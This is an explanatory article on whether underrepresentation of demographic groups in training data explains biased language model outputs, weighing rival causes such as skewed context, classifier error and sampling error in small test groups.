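# Does the representation of demographic groups in training data explain bias in language model outputs?

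## The claim that underrepresentation causes bias, and the rival explanations

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word, which lets it continue a sentence from its opening. Researchers can compare the continuations it produces for openings that mention different groups of people. They often find that openings mentioning one nationality, religion or gender lead to more insulting, hostile or stereotyped text than openings mentioning another. A common explanation, the representation explanation, is that the groups with worse results are underrepresented, either in the text the model learned from or in the material researchers test it with.

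*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's technical report on its Llama 2 models, contains figures that seem to fit the claim that underrepresentation causes bias. When the smallest model continued sentences about Mexicans, an automatic classifier labelled 31.15% of the continuations toxic, compared with 16.53% for sentences about Asians. The report also gives the share of training documents that contain particular words. "Mexican" occurs in 4.9% of the documents that name a nationality, and 14.83% of all documents name one, so the word occurs in about 0.7% of the corpus. "Asian" occurs in 7.4% of the 19.51% that name a race or ethnicity, or about 1.4% of the corpus. The group with nearly twice the toxicity rate therefore appears in about half as many documents, but two groups are far too few to show that the difference in word counts causes the difference in toxicity.

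Meta's researchers made a claim of this kind cautiously, about pronouns. "He" pronouns occur in 50.73% of the documents they counted and "she" pronouns in 28.45%, which they wrote "could mean" that the model learns less about contexts that mention "she" and so produces "he" more often. Six months later, the survey *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024) repeated the reasoning as fact. *ROBBIE* (Esiobu, Tan and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of bias tests, suggested that the rarity of words for gender and sexual minorities in common corpora may worsen bias against LGBTQ+ people. The idea is now standard, and *Bias in Large Language Models* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists over- and underrepresentation first among the ways in which training data introduces bias. It gives the example that men may be overrepresented in datasets about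 leadership or science, while women appear more often in caregiving roles. This is an odd example, because the pattern would remain even if women accounted for half of all mentions in a corpus. It concerns the contexts in which a group is mentioned, which is a separate matter from how often the group is mentioned.

### Three meanings of "underrepresented"

In the narrow sense, representation means how often a corpus names a group, whatever the surrounding text is like. Calling a group underrepresented still requires a standard of comparison. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes representation bias, where a dataset does not represent groups equally, from population bias, where its proportions do not match those of the target population. A religion with 2% of a country's people and 2% of the mentions is underrepresented by the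 first standard but not by the second.

Representation can also refer to authorship. Members of a group may write very little of a corpus in which other people discuss them constantly. Görge and colleagues include both mentions and authorship when they describe correcting an imbalance with extra text "about and/or authored by" members of the group. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes quality filters that push training data away from a group's own perspectives and towards misinformed accounts by outsiders. Such filters might barely change how often the group is mentioned.

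Groups can also be underrepresented in the tests used to measure bias. In a separate evaluation, of how positive the model's text is, Meta left out Hinduism and atheism because they were "underrepresented with only 12 and 29 prompts". The prompts are sentence beginnings from Wikipedia that the model has to continue. They came from *BOLD* (2021), which has 639 prompts for seven religious and spiritual groups and 7,657 for four racial groups. Imbalances within a single test can be larger still. Among the toxic prompts in one of the datasets that Esiobu and colleagues built, 29 are labeled "Asian" and "female" and 1,105 are labeled "white" and "male". A shortage of prompts limits what anyone can conclude from a model's score, though it doesn't affect what the model has learned. A rate from 29 outputs may lie far from the model's true rate by chance alone, which is called sampling error.

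### How a group gets its score

The toxicity rates for Mexicans and Asians come from prompting models with ToxiGen, a set of machine-written sentences about 13 minority groups, some harmless and some implicitly hostile. Other prompt sets use templates such as "The woman worked as", in which only the group changes. In collected sentences, the prompts about one group may be more hostile than those about another, and the model may continue in the same tone. Templates avoid this problem, though they are stilted.

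The model then writes continuations of each prompt. Most of the usual methods draw each next word at random from the model's predicted probabilities (Chang and Bergen, 2023, *Language Model Behavior*), so the same prompt can yield an insult on the first attempt and a harmless sentence on the second. Some researchers take a single continuation per prompt, while *Aya Model* (2024) took 800 for openings such as "All Black women are".

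Next, a classifier, itself a trained program, estimates how likely each continuation is to be rude, hateful or abusive. This estimate is the toxicity score. Researchers usually count a continuation as toxic if its score reaches a cut-off, which is 0.5 in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), and report the share of continuations that are toxic. In the worked example in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the classifier marks one continuation in three as toxic, so the rate is 1/3. Some papers instead report the chance that at least one of a prompt's continuations is toxic. That chance rises with the number of continuations, so a figure from 800 continuations per prompt can't be compared with a figure from 25.

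Finally the researchers sort the results by subgroup, meaning one demographic category within the test: one religion, say, or one combination of race and gender. Esiobu and colleagues write the rate for a subgroup *s* with *K* prompts as

rate(*s*) = (*y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*ₖ) / *K*

where each *y* is 1 if the classifier calls the continuation negative and 0 if it does not. They compare this with the background rate, the same fraction over all prompts in the test. Suppose 90 of 600 continuations are negative, a background rate of 15%, and 10 of the 40 about one subgroup are negative, a rate of 25%. That subgroup lies above the background. Their summary figure, BiasScore, is the percentage of subgroups above it. In practice they compare the background with the upper end of a 95% confidence interval around each subgroup's rate, so a subgroup counts as above unless there is enough evidence that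 it is not. Few prompts make for a wide interval, and a small subgroup is therefore easier to flag.

Measuring toxicity misses a good deal, because a polite sentence can still present someone as a criminal. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) introduced regard to address this. Regard is a label for how favourably a text presents the person it is about, as distinct from the text's overall sentiment. For example, "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" has positive sentiment but negative regard towards XYZ, while "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" has negative sentiment but positive regard.

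Stereotype benchmarks, of which CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet are the best known, compare the probabilities a model gives to a stereotyped sentence and to a counterpart that breaks the stereotype. A model without this bias would give the stereotyped sentence the higher probability in about half the pairs. The benchmarks don't require generated continuations or a classifier, so a model can score badly without ever writing an abusive sentence.

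Which version of a model researchers test also matters, because each stage of training uses its own data, with its own mix of demographic groups. Pre-training, the first and longest stage, teaches a model to predict text from a very large corpus and produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) describes the post-training stages for OLMo 3, a model family with public training data. The model is fine-tuned on instructions with example answers, then trained on pairs of better and worse responses, then trained by reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

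### Harmful content, omission and poorer performance

Toxicity and regard both concern harmful content about a group, but "bias" can also mean omission, or erasure, where the model hardly mentions the group at all. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* treats this separately from toxicity and measures it by counting the words for each group across a model's outputs. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) divides a group's share of the characters in a model's stories by its share of a comparison population. A group with 20% of the population and 5% of the characters has a ratio of 0.25. A model that never wrote about the group would have a ratio of zero, even though it produced nothing toxic about the group.

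Another kind of bias is poorer performance on text written by members of a demographic group, for example in a dialect. Ziems and colleagues call this a quality-of-service harm. It can get worse even as a model produces less harmful content. According to *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), methods that reduce toxic output also steer models away from African American English and from mentions of minority identities, because the classifiers they use have learned to treat both as signs of toxicity.

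The representation explanation is more plausible for some of these than for others. A model that reproduces the frequencies of its training text will mention rare groups rarely, and a model that has seen little of a dialect will probably handle it badly. Explaining harmful content takes a further step, because text about a group can be scarce without being hostile. Anyone who blames scarcity for a high toxicity rate has to explain where the hostility comes from. Meta's remark about pronouns didn't need that step, since Meta predicted only that "she" would appear less often.

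### What else could produce the gap

If a model produces more toxic text about some groups because its training data mentions them less often, then across many groups the toxicity rate should fall as mentions rise. Adding text about a rarely mentioned group should also lower its rate, even if the proportion of hostile text stays the same. There are at least five other explanations for the gap, and some of them can be true together.

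The closest rival explanation is that bias comes from the words, roles and judgements that occur together with a group's name. A group may appear in millions of documents, a large share of them about crime or war. If these associations cause the gap between groups, the rate of toxic outputs about a group should rise with the proportion of its mentions that are hostile, regardless of how many mentions there are, and adding more text of the same kind should not reduce it.

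Sampling error can produce a gap between groups even if the training data is not at fault. If it is responsible, the gap should shrink or change sign as researchers add prompts, and the groups with the fewest prompts should appear at both the least toxic and most toxic ends of the ranking.

The measured bias may also come from the scoring tool. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) describes Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, as often flagging neutral statements about demographic groups as attacks on identity. If the classifier causes the gap between groups, an equally clear gap should appear when it scores harmless sentences written by people, and the gap should narrow when careful human readers score the text instead.

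Before training starts, developers discard documents that a word list or classifier marks as toxic or low quality, and this filtering may cause bias. If it does, models trained with and without the filter, but otherwise identical, should differ most in their outputs about the groups whose text the filter removed. This explanation overlaps with underrepresentation, because a filter can make a group rare in the training data. Filtering also means that counts from the raw web may not match the data a model was trained on. Meta cited the risk of "accidental demographic erasure" as a reason for not filtering the Llama 2 data further.

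If post-training, the last stage, is the source of the bias, the gap between groups should appear, widen or reverse from the base model to later versions of the same model, even though they all share one pre-training corpus.

The figures for Mexicans and Asians come from a base model, so post-training cannot have produced them. Extra filtering by Meta is also ruled out, though whoever assembled the underlying datasets may have filtered them earlier. Hostile associations, sampling error and a biased classifier could each still have caused the gap, whether or not the lower word count contributed. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a study that varies one factor while holding others fixed.

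### What "residual" bias means

Researchers who address one or more of these causes often find that some difference between groups, called residual bias, remains. In a statistical analysis, the term means the difference left after accounting for the known causes. This difference is unexplained by definition, and the lack of another explanation is not in itself evidence that underrepresentation caused it.

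The other, practical use is for the difference that remains after mitigation, a deliberate attempt to reduce bias. Average toxicity and differences between groups need not fall together. Esiobu and colleagues applied self-debiasing, which suppresses words typical of biased text, to the older model GPT-2. Its toxicity rate on ToxiGen prompts fell from 11.9% to 6.3%, but the share of subgroups above the background rate fell only from 71.4% to 64.3%.

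A score of zero is not conclusive either. The chat versions of Llama 2 produced effectively no toxic text on the ToxiGen prompts, so there was no gap between groups to measure there. *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024) hypothesizes that such results come more from overfitting to familiar tests than from effective mitigation, and that toxic behaviour can persist outside those tests. Mitigation also depends on its own data, which can leave out groups too. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) acknowledges that many countries, ethnicities and religions do not appear in the existing bias datasets. A method that learns from those datasets may therefore leave the bias against these groups in place.

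## Theory: what having less data about a group does to a model

Statistical theory describes how having less data about a group usually makes a model's predictions about it less accurate. Most of this theory concerns classifiers, programs that assign labels such as "income above $50,000", which are either right or wrong. A language model that writes an insult isn't wrong in the same way, because the insult may accurately predict what its training text contains. The theory therefore applies directly to poor accuracy, but it needs further assumptions to apply to hostility.

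### Splitting an error gap into noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a classifier's errors into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that even the best possible prediction would leave, because the recorded information doesn't fully determine the outcome. For example, two people with identical census entries can earn different salaries. The other two describe what would happen if the same algorithm were trained many times, each time on a new random sample of the same size. Bias, which has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in the debate, is the error of the algorithm's typical prediction, averaged over all those samples, compared with the best possible prediction. A straight line fitted to a curved pattern has this kind of bias however much data it gets. Variance is the error that arises because predictions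 change with the random sample and scatter around the typical one.

Their theorem is that the expected error for a group *a* is the sum of the three, each averaged over the group's members:

error(*a*) = *N*ₐ + *B*ₐ + *V*ₐ

The gap between group 0 and group 1 is then

gap = |(*N*₀ − *N*₁) + (*B*₀ − *B*₁) + (*V*₀ − *V*₁)|

This holds without modification for squared errors. For yes-or-no predictions, the noise and variance terms are multiplied by weights that can be negative. For example, when the typical prediction is wrong, variation around it reduces the error, because the only other possible answer is correct.

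The number of examples affects the gap mainly through variance. A model trained on 50 members of a group will give quite different predictions for that group if it is trained on a different 50. Noise doesn't depend on the number of examples. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between two groups, no model can be expected to close the gap unless it is given new kinds of information or makes its predictions worse than they need to be.

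### Drawing a learning curve for each group

This leads to a practical test. Researchers train the model on larger and larger samples, plot each group's error against the number of examples from that group, *n*, and fit the curve

error = *α* / *n*^*β* + *δ*

The first term shrinks as *n* grows. The constant *δ*, the level at which the curve flattens out, consists of noise plus the statistical bias that remains with unlimited data. Enough data will close the gap between two groups if their curves flatten at the same level, but not if the levels differ.

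Chen and colleagues ran the test on three datasets and got a different result on each. In a dataset of book reviews, 82% of the reviews were of books by men, and a model predicting each review's rating from its text had a mean squared error of 0.224 for men's books and 0.358 for women's. The two fitted curves flattened at almost the same level. When the researchers held the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and added only reviews of women's books, the error for women's books fell far below the error for men's. In this dataset, a shortage of data seems to explain the gap.

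A model trained on census data missed high earners more often among women than among men. This gap shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, but curves fitted to the results predicted that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. Much of the gap came from executives and managers, among whom the model missed 41.2% of the high-earning women and 15.7% of the high-earning men. One possible reason is that the recorded variables explain men's salaries better than women's in those jobs.

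A model predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, and among cancer patients its error rate ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. Chen and colleagues estimated that adding more patients would not help, and recommended recording more about each one, such as laboratory results. Across all patients, error was lowest for Hispanic patients, although they made up about 3% of the data and white patients made up 71%.

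The levels at which the curves flatten are extrapolations, and Chen and colleagues warn that they are hard to estimate from samples of ordinary size. Direct comparisons, such as the one in which they added only reviews of women's books, are safer to rely on.

### When data about other groups helps

A model usually learns about all groups together, so data about one can improve its predictions about another. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, add a term for this. With *m* examples from the group and *n* examples in total, the group's error is roughly

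error = *σ*² / *m*^*p* + *τ*² / *n*^*q* + *δ*

where *σ* measures how much the group's own data matters and *τ* how much data of any kind matters. Their simplest example is a linear model in which two groups share every slope but have different starting levels. Salary might rise with education at the same rate for both groups, from a lower base in one. Everyone's data helps to estimate the slope, but only the group's own data helps to estimate its base, and this adds an error proportional to 1/*m*.

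Extra data about a group helps much less when the model already has many examples from that group. If *p* = 1, going from 100 examples to 200 reduces the first term by 0.005*σ*², while going from 10,000 to 10,100 reduces it by about 0.000001*σ*². An extra example from a different group reduces only the second term. Because small groups gain so much from their own data, they should be overrepresented in the training data even when the aim is the best average accuracy over the whole population. With two groups, *p* = 1 and the same *σ* for both, a group that is 10% of the population should supply 25% of the training data.

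The formula gave different results for different groups when it was fitted to real datasets. Only a group's own examples mattered when a model sorted photographs of animals and vehicles, while the total number of examples mattered more for predicting book ratings. In a set of skin images, data about other patients helped with patients under 55 but not with those aged 55 and over. The estimates were also unstable. When Rolf and colleagues used ten small pilot samples to choose the mix for a larger dataset of book reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%. In the skin images, removing one study that supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images improved performance on the other studies, which the formula doesn't allow for.

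More recent experiments give further reason to doubt that a group's share of the data always matters. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained existing models further on eleven versions of a dataset, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% while keeping the total size fixed. The tasks included reading chest X-rays and recognising toxic comments. For some groups, accuracy was the same whether the further training used only that group or left it out, while for others it changed by around 10 percentage points. A group's scarcity in the earlier training data did not reliably predict whether it would benefit from a larger share.

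A better predictor was how differently the model represents the two groups. A model turns each input into a list of numbers before it chooses a label. Alloula and colleagues compare the distributions of these lists for two groups with the same true label. If the distributions differ by at most *ε*, on a scale from 0 to 1, then changing the groups' shares of the training data can change either group's accuracy by at most 2*ε* plus the change in overall accuracy. The proof assumes that the representation stays fixed. In experiments where it could change, accuracy still depended more on a group's share when the model separated the groups more. Demographic groups were generally less separated than technical categories such as the angle of an X-ray. All the tasks were yes-or-no classifications, so the result doesn't apply directly to text generation.

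### From prediction errors to generated text

These theories all treat the training labels as correct. Chen and colleagues explicitly set aside prejudice in the labels. D'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta (2019) point out in *Conscientious Classification* that, without that assumption, a classifier with unlimited data would be "a perfect mirror" of the process that produced the data, including any discrimination in it. A language model with no statistical bias and no variance would likewise reproduce the hostility in its corpus exactly.

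Pre-training penalises a model for giving a low probability to the word that actually comes next. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. After a group's name, the target for hostile words is therefore

P(hostile | group) = hostile mentions of the group / all mentions of the group

Doubling every mention of the group, without changing what is said about it, doubles both the numerator and the denominator of this fraction, so the target stays the same.

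Suppose that 5% of mentions are hostile for each of two groups, and that a corpus mentions one group 1,000,000 times and the other 1,000 times. If each mention is an independent draw, the standard error of the hostile share, meaning the typical size of its chance error, is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / *n*)

The chance error is about 0.02 percentage points for the common group and 0.7 points for the rare one. A model that learned each share directly from the text would usually estimate the rare group's share at between 4.3% and 5.7%. The expected gap between the groups is zero, because chance error is as likely to make the text about the rare group kinder as harsher.

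Real mentions are not independent, since one article may name a group ten times in the same tone. If the 1,000 mentions came from 100 such articles, the standard error would be about 2.2 points. For extremely rare groups, the errors are also lopsided. With ten mentions and a true hostile share of 5%, there is a 60% chance that none is hostile, so the data would understate the hostile share for most groups of this size and greatly overstate it for a few.

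Chance error in the training data is a poor explanation for large gaps between well-known groups. The toxicity rates for Mexicans and Asians in *Llama 2* differed by 14.6 points. Even in a corpus of 10 million documents, the 0.7% that contain "Mexican" would number 70,000. If 5% of those were hostile, the standard error of that share would be below 0.1 points.

Mention frequency does affect how often a model leaves a group out. After an opening that names no group, such as "My neighbour is", a group with a thousandth of the mentions will appear far less often. For the same reason, a model will name common groups more often after hostile openings. In the example above, the corpus contains 50,000 hostile mentions of the common group and 50 of the rare one, so frequency would make the model about a thousand times as likely to name the common group after an opening such as "The thief was". Most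 toxicity tests name the group in the prompt, which removes this effect.

Models also tend to produce more generic text about groups that are rare in their training data. D'Alessandro and colleagues describe how a learning algorithm with few examples of a group falls back on average trends in the data to avoid overfitting, or treating the accidents of a small sample as general rules. At least one component of language models has a similar effect. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found that a set of fixed adjustments near the model's output moves its predictions closer to the overall word frequencies of the corpus. Removing them made rare words more probable. The effect was smaller in larger models.

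So rarity alone predicts chance errors in both directions, generic text, and omission, but not that text about a group will be more hostile than text about others. Greater hostility requires skewed content, either in the corpus's text about the group or in what the model uses to fill the gap. Defenders of the representation explanation can still argue that rarity leads to hostility indirectly, which could happen in three main ways.

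### Associations carried over from other groups

A model with little text about a group may rely on text about groups that appear in similar sentences. For example, suppose 5% of a group's own mentions are hostile, and the model combines them with the equivalent of 1,000 mentions of a similar group, 15% of which are hostile. The hostile share of the combined mentions is 10% if the group has 1,000 mentions of its own, and almost exactly 5% if it has 1,000,000.

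This is the best theoretical case for the representation explanation. Adding 9,000 mentions of the rare group, still 5% hostile, would lower its rate from 10% to about 5.9%, so the number of mentions would matter. But the direction of the effect depends on the similar group. If that group's text were only 1% hostile, the rare group's rate would start at 3%, and more text about the rare group would raise it. Rarity would produce hostility in general only if rare groups resembled groups whose text is more hostile than average.

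In *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) studied 3,757 American first names in four older models. Models often split an uncommon word into fragments that also occur in other words, and associations could spread from one name to another through these shared fragments. BERT, one of the four, kept 62% of white men's names whole but only 8% of Black women's. In all four models, the internal representation of a rare name also changed less from one sentence to another than that of a common name. This fits the prediction that models write more generic text about what is rare in their training data.

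Wolfe and Caliskan's evidence that rarer names have more negative associations is much weaker. For names typical of racial minorities, they measured the correlation between a name's frequency and how closely the model associated it with pleasant rather than unpleasant words. In BERT the correlation was 0.49 on a list of 25 words of each kind, so rarer names tended to have less pleasant associations. On a list of eight words it was −0.02. In GPT-2, which is trained to predict the next word, it was close to zero on both lists, and in XLNet it was slightly negative on the longer list. Gender stereotypes in BERT showed the opposite pattern, with more common women's names linked more strongly to family rather than career.

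Wolfe and Caliskan attributed their findings to overfitting, but a later correction removed part of the evidence for this. In *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, Wolfe (2022) reported a bug in the code that compared representations across a model's layers. After fixing it, he could no longer show a significant relationship between the results of that comparison and a name's frequency.

Rare names can also look negative without any similar group being involved. *A Novel Method for Analysing Racial Bias* recounts an argument by van Loon and colleagues (2022) about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in older systems such as word2vec. These systems place common words near other common words and rare words near other rare ones. Positive words are more common than negative ones, so a rare name can end up further from positive words even if nobody wrote anything hostile about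 people with that name. Frequency would then affect the measurement, but it is less clear that it affects the text a model writes, and the near-zero results for GPT-2 are a reason to doubt it.

### Limited capacity

A model has a fixed number of parameters, the adjustable values that store what it learns. Training lowers the average penalty for wrong predictions over the whole corpus, so a pattern that occurs a million times influences those values far more than one that occurs a thousand times. A model too small to learn both will learn the common one. In Chen and colleagues' terms, this is a gap in statistical bias, and adding more data with the same mix won't necessarily close it.

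In the extreme case, a model can store only one figure for the share of mentions that are hostile, and must use it for two groups. If 5% of the common group's 1,000,000 mentions are hostile and 1% of the rare group's 1,000 mentions are, the model will learn about 5% for both. It will then produce more hostile text about the rare group than that group's own mentions justify. If 20% of the rare group's mentions were hostile, it would produce much less than they justify. In both cases, limited capacity makes the model's output about the two groups more alike, so it does not readily explain a gap between them.

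Studies of dialect show this tendency to fall back on the common case. In *DialectLLM* (2026), smaller models asked to identify varieties of English tended to choose the well-documented ones, whatever the true dialect. Even Claude Opus 4.1, a large model, identified Canadian English correctly only 33% of the time and labelled 31% of the Canadian conversations as American, an error that involves no hostility towards Canadians.

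Making models larger does not always bring their performance on rare groups closer to their performance on common ones, which suggests that capacity is not the only obstacle. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models of different sizes and measured how well they predicted written English from different countries. More computing power improved predictions for every country, but the gap with American English narrowed for Canada, hardly changed for Singapore and widened for Nigeria and Sri Lanka. Countries with more English speakers online when the test texts were collected tended to catch up faster, with a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84 across ten countries and regions.

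Held and colleagues then varied model size and the amount of training text separately. Adding text with the same mix left the relative gaps almost unchanged, while increasing model size shifted them much as extra computing power had. The additional capacity therefore seems to have gone disproportionately to the varieties that were already common. By contrast, *Scaling Language Models* (2021) had earlier found that larger versions of DeepMind's Gopher models improved at predicting tweets in African American-aligned and white-aligned English at roughly the same rate, so the gap remained.

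This is good evidence that representation affects how well a model handles a group's own language, but a model can predict Nigerian English badly without writing anything hostile about Nigerians.

### Why frequency and content are confounded

Rarely mentioned groups may also be the ones mentioned in the worst contexts. People writing in English may mention a small nationality almost only when they report a war or a crime. Frequency and content then vary together, so comparing groups can't separate their effects.

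Suppose that, for every group, 1% of mentions in everyday contexts and 30% of mentions in reports of crime and conflict are hostile. The corpus mentions one group 900,000 times in everyday contexts and 100,000 times in such reports. It mentions another group 10,000 times in everyday contexts and 40,000 times in such reports. The hostile share is 3.9% for the first group and 24.2% for the second. The shares differ because a larger proportion of the second group's mentions are in reports of crime and conflict. Doubling its mentions in the same proportions would leave its share at 24.2%, even though a chart of hostility against mention frequency would make rarity look like the cause.

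Adding 350,000 everyday mentions would lower the group's hostile share to 3.9%. This is probably what many people have in mind when they call for better representation, and it works completely in this example because the new text changes how the group is typically described. Adding 350,000 more reports of conflict instead would make the group just as common but raise its hostile share to about 29%. An experiment that adds only favourable or ordinary text therefore can't show whether the change in quantity or the change in content made the difference.

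The confounding can also run the other way, with hostility accompanying *more* mentions of a group. D'Alessandro and colleagues describe managers who watch one group of employees more closely than others. Even if that group is late for work no more often than anyone else, the managers will record more of its lateness, and the records will link the group with bad behaviour. Similarly, if the press constantly treats a group with suspicion, it could mention that group often and describe it unfavourably.

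Even a common first name, such as Donald, can have negative associations in a model. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord found in *You are grounded!* that models tie some given names to a particular famous person. When the models continued the opening "Donald is a", the results differed substantially from those for other names and were often more negative. More text of the same kind about Donald Trump would not make the continuations less negative.

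## How unequal sample sizes distort scores for small groups

Even a model that was equally toxic about every group could appear to treat the groups with few test prompts worse.

### Small groups get more extreme scores

Suppose a model's true toxicity rate is 10% for every group, and researchers take one continuation per prompt. The standard error of a group's observed rate is then 6.7 percentage points for 20 prompts and 0.67 points for 2,000, by the same formula as for hostile mentions in a corpus. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) proves that, for any score, the variance of a subgroup's average is proportional to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of independent items in the subgroup.

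If the true rate of toxic outputs is 10% for every group, a group with 20 prompts has a 12% chance of showing no toxicity and a 13% chance of showing a rate of 20% or more. In a test with five groups of 20 prompts and five of 2,000, one of the small groups will have the highest rate about 86% of the time, and one will have the lowest about 92% of the time. Anyone who looked only at the highest toxicity rates would conclude that the model is biased against underrepresented groups.

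Small samples can also hide real bias. If a model's true rate is 20% for one group and 10% for everyone else, a test with 20 prompts for that group will still show a rate of 10% or less about one time in five.

The same instability appears with real models. Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023), in *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, trained 200 models to predict people's occupations from short biographies, using 50 random samples at each of four sizes. In the smallest samples, of 10,000 biographies, the models classified only 41 people in the test set as surgeons. Most of these models recognised female surgeons less often than male ones, but some recognised female surgeons more often. The training sets shrank along with the test sets, so part of this instability comes from real differences between the models.

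A toxicity rate from a small sample is noisy, but it is right on average. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues, 2025) describes further problems with measures of a classifier's performance that combine the counts of true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. Five items can be divided among these four counts in only 56 ways, compared with 176,851 ways for 100 items. Adding a single item to a small group can therefore noticeably change which scores are possible and how likely each one is. Some scores can also be undefined. For example, the true positive rate is the share of actual positives that the classifier finds, and a small group may contain no actual positives. Briscoe and colleagues found substantial distortion in groups of fewer than 50 items and very little once a group had about 100.

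### Why overall disparity comes out too high

Researchers often summarise the differences between many groups in a single number, such as the variance of the groups' scores. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove that this number is too high on average, because it includes sampling error as well as real differences.

Let *μ*ₖ be the true rate for group *k*, *Y*ₖ the observed rate and *σ*ₖ² its sampling variance, and let there be *K* groups. A bar marks an average over groups. The observed variance between groups is

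Σ(*Y*ₖ − *Ȳ*)² / (*K* − 1)

The sum in the numerator equals Σ*Y*ₖ² − *KȲ*². The expected square of a random quantity is the square of its mean plus its variance, so *Y*ₖ² is on average *μ*ₖ² + *σ*ₖ². Chance errors partly cancel when averaged over groups, so *Ȳ*² is on average only *μ̄*² + Σ*σ*ₖ² / *K*². The expected value of the numerator is therefore

Σ(*μ*ₖ − *μ̄*)² + Σ*σ*ₖ² × (*K* − 1) / *K*

Dividing by *K* − 1 gives

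expected observed variance = true variance + average of the *σ*ₖ²

For example, suppose the true rates average 10% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each group has 20 prompts. The observed rates will have a standard deviation of about 7.3 points. Small samples inflate the spread even when only some groups have them. If all ten groups have a true rate of 10%, but five have 20 prompts and five have 2,000, the observed rates will still have a standard deviation of about 4.8 points.

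Lum and colleagues found the same upward error in five other measures, including the difference between the highest and lowest scores. In one simulation they divided about 5,000 people into anywhere from 5 to 150 equal-sized groups, and the exaggeration grew with the number of groups. A model can therefore seem more biased by language than by age simply because there are more languages than age bands.

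Calibration error measures the difference between a model's predicted risks and how often the predicted events happen. The standard versions also give higher values for smaller groups even if the predictions are equally well calibrated, as Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) explain in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*.

Lum and colleagues correct the variance by subtracting the average of the groups' estimated sampling variances. If the result is negative, they set it to zero. For a rate, each group's sampling variance is estimated as *Y*ₖ(1 − *Y*ₖ) / *n*ₖ. One weakness is that a group with no toxic continuations gets an estimated sampling variance of zero, as if its rate were known exactly.

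### Why a plain bootstrap doesn't solve the problem

Researchers often measure uncertainty with a bootstrap. They repeatedly draw samples with replacement from the observed data and recalculate the result each time. The middle 95% of the results forms a 95% confidence interval.

This works badly for the variance between groups. The observed rates already contain one round of chance error, and resampling adds another. Lum and colleagues show that the variance of a resampled rate is

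2*μ*(1 − *μ*) / *n* − *μ*(1 − *μ*) / *n*²

which is almost double the original sampling variance. With a true rate of 10% and 20 prompts, the standard deviation rises from 6.7 to 9.4 points. Subtracting the ordinary sampling variance from each resample therefore removes only about half of the error. Lum and colleagues instead subtract an estimate of the whole expression, which they call a double correction.

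They tested the methods on simulated data with 5,000 observations in 100 groups. The table gives the percentage of simulations in which a 95% interval contained the true variance. This percentage should be about 95%.

| Simulated groups | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same true performance, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Same true performance, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
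| Different true performance, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Different true performance, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When there was no disparity, the uncorrected intervals indicated one every time. Lum and colleagues also used real census data to examine how often a model identified high earners. The uncorrected intervals suggested clear differences by race and by age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

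### Picking out the worst group

Sampling error has an even larger effect when researchers single out the group with the highest rate. If ten groups all have a true rate of 10% and each is tested with 20 prompts, the highest observed rate is about 21% on average and the lowest about 1%. With 2,000 prompts per group, the averages would be about 11% and 9%.

Esiobu and colleagues name the worst-scoring group for each of 17 combinations of model and generation settings. One of their prompt sets, HolisticBiasR, puts more than 700 descriptions of people into templates to make 214,460 prompts, an average of roughly 300 per description. With 300 prompts, a 95% interval around a 60% rate of negative continuations would be about 11 points wide. But in 16 of the 17 cases, the interval for the worst-scoring description was at least 30 points wide. For GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, that description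 was "an addict", with an interval from 50% to 100%. Eight negative continuations out of ten would produce that interval. The worst-scoring descriptions therefore seem mostly to have had very few prompts, as one would expect if chance contributed to their scores.

Chance probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. In 12 of the 17 cases, the worst description referred to addiction or a criminal record, and even the lower limit of 50% for "an addict" is far above GPT2-XL's background rate of 18.5%. But exactly which group ranks worst is unreliable. For one version of Meta's original LLaMa model, the worst group changed from "an asylum seeker" to "an Ashkenazi Jew" when only the method of choosing each next word changed.

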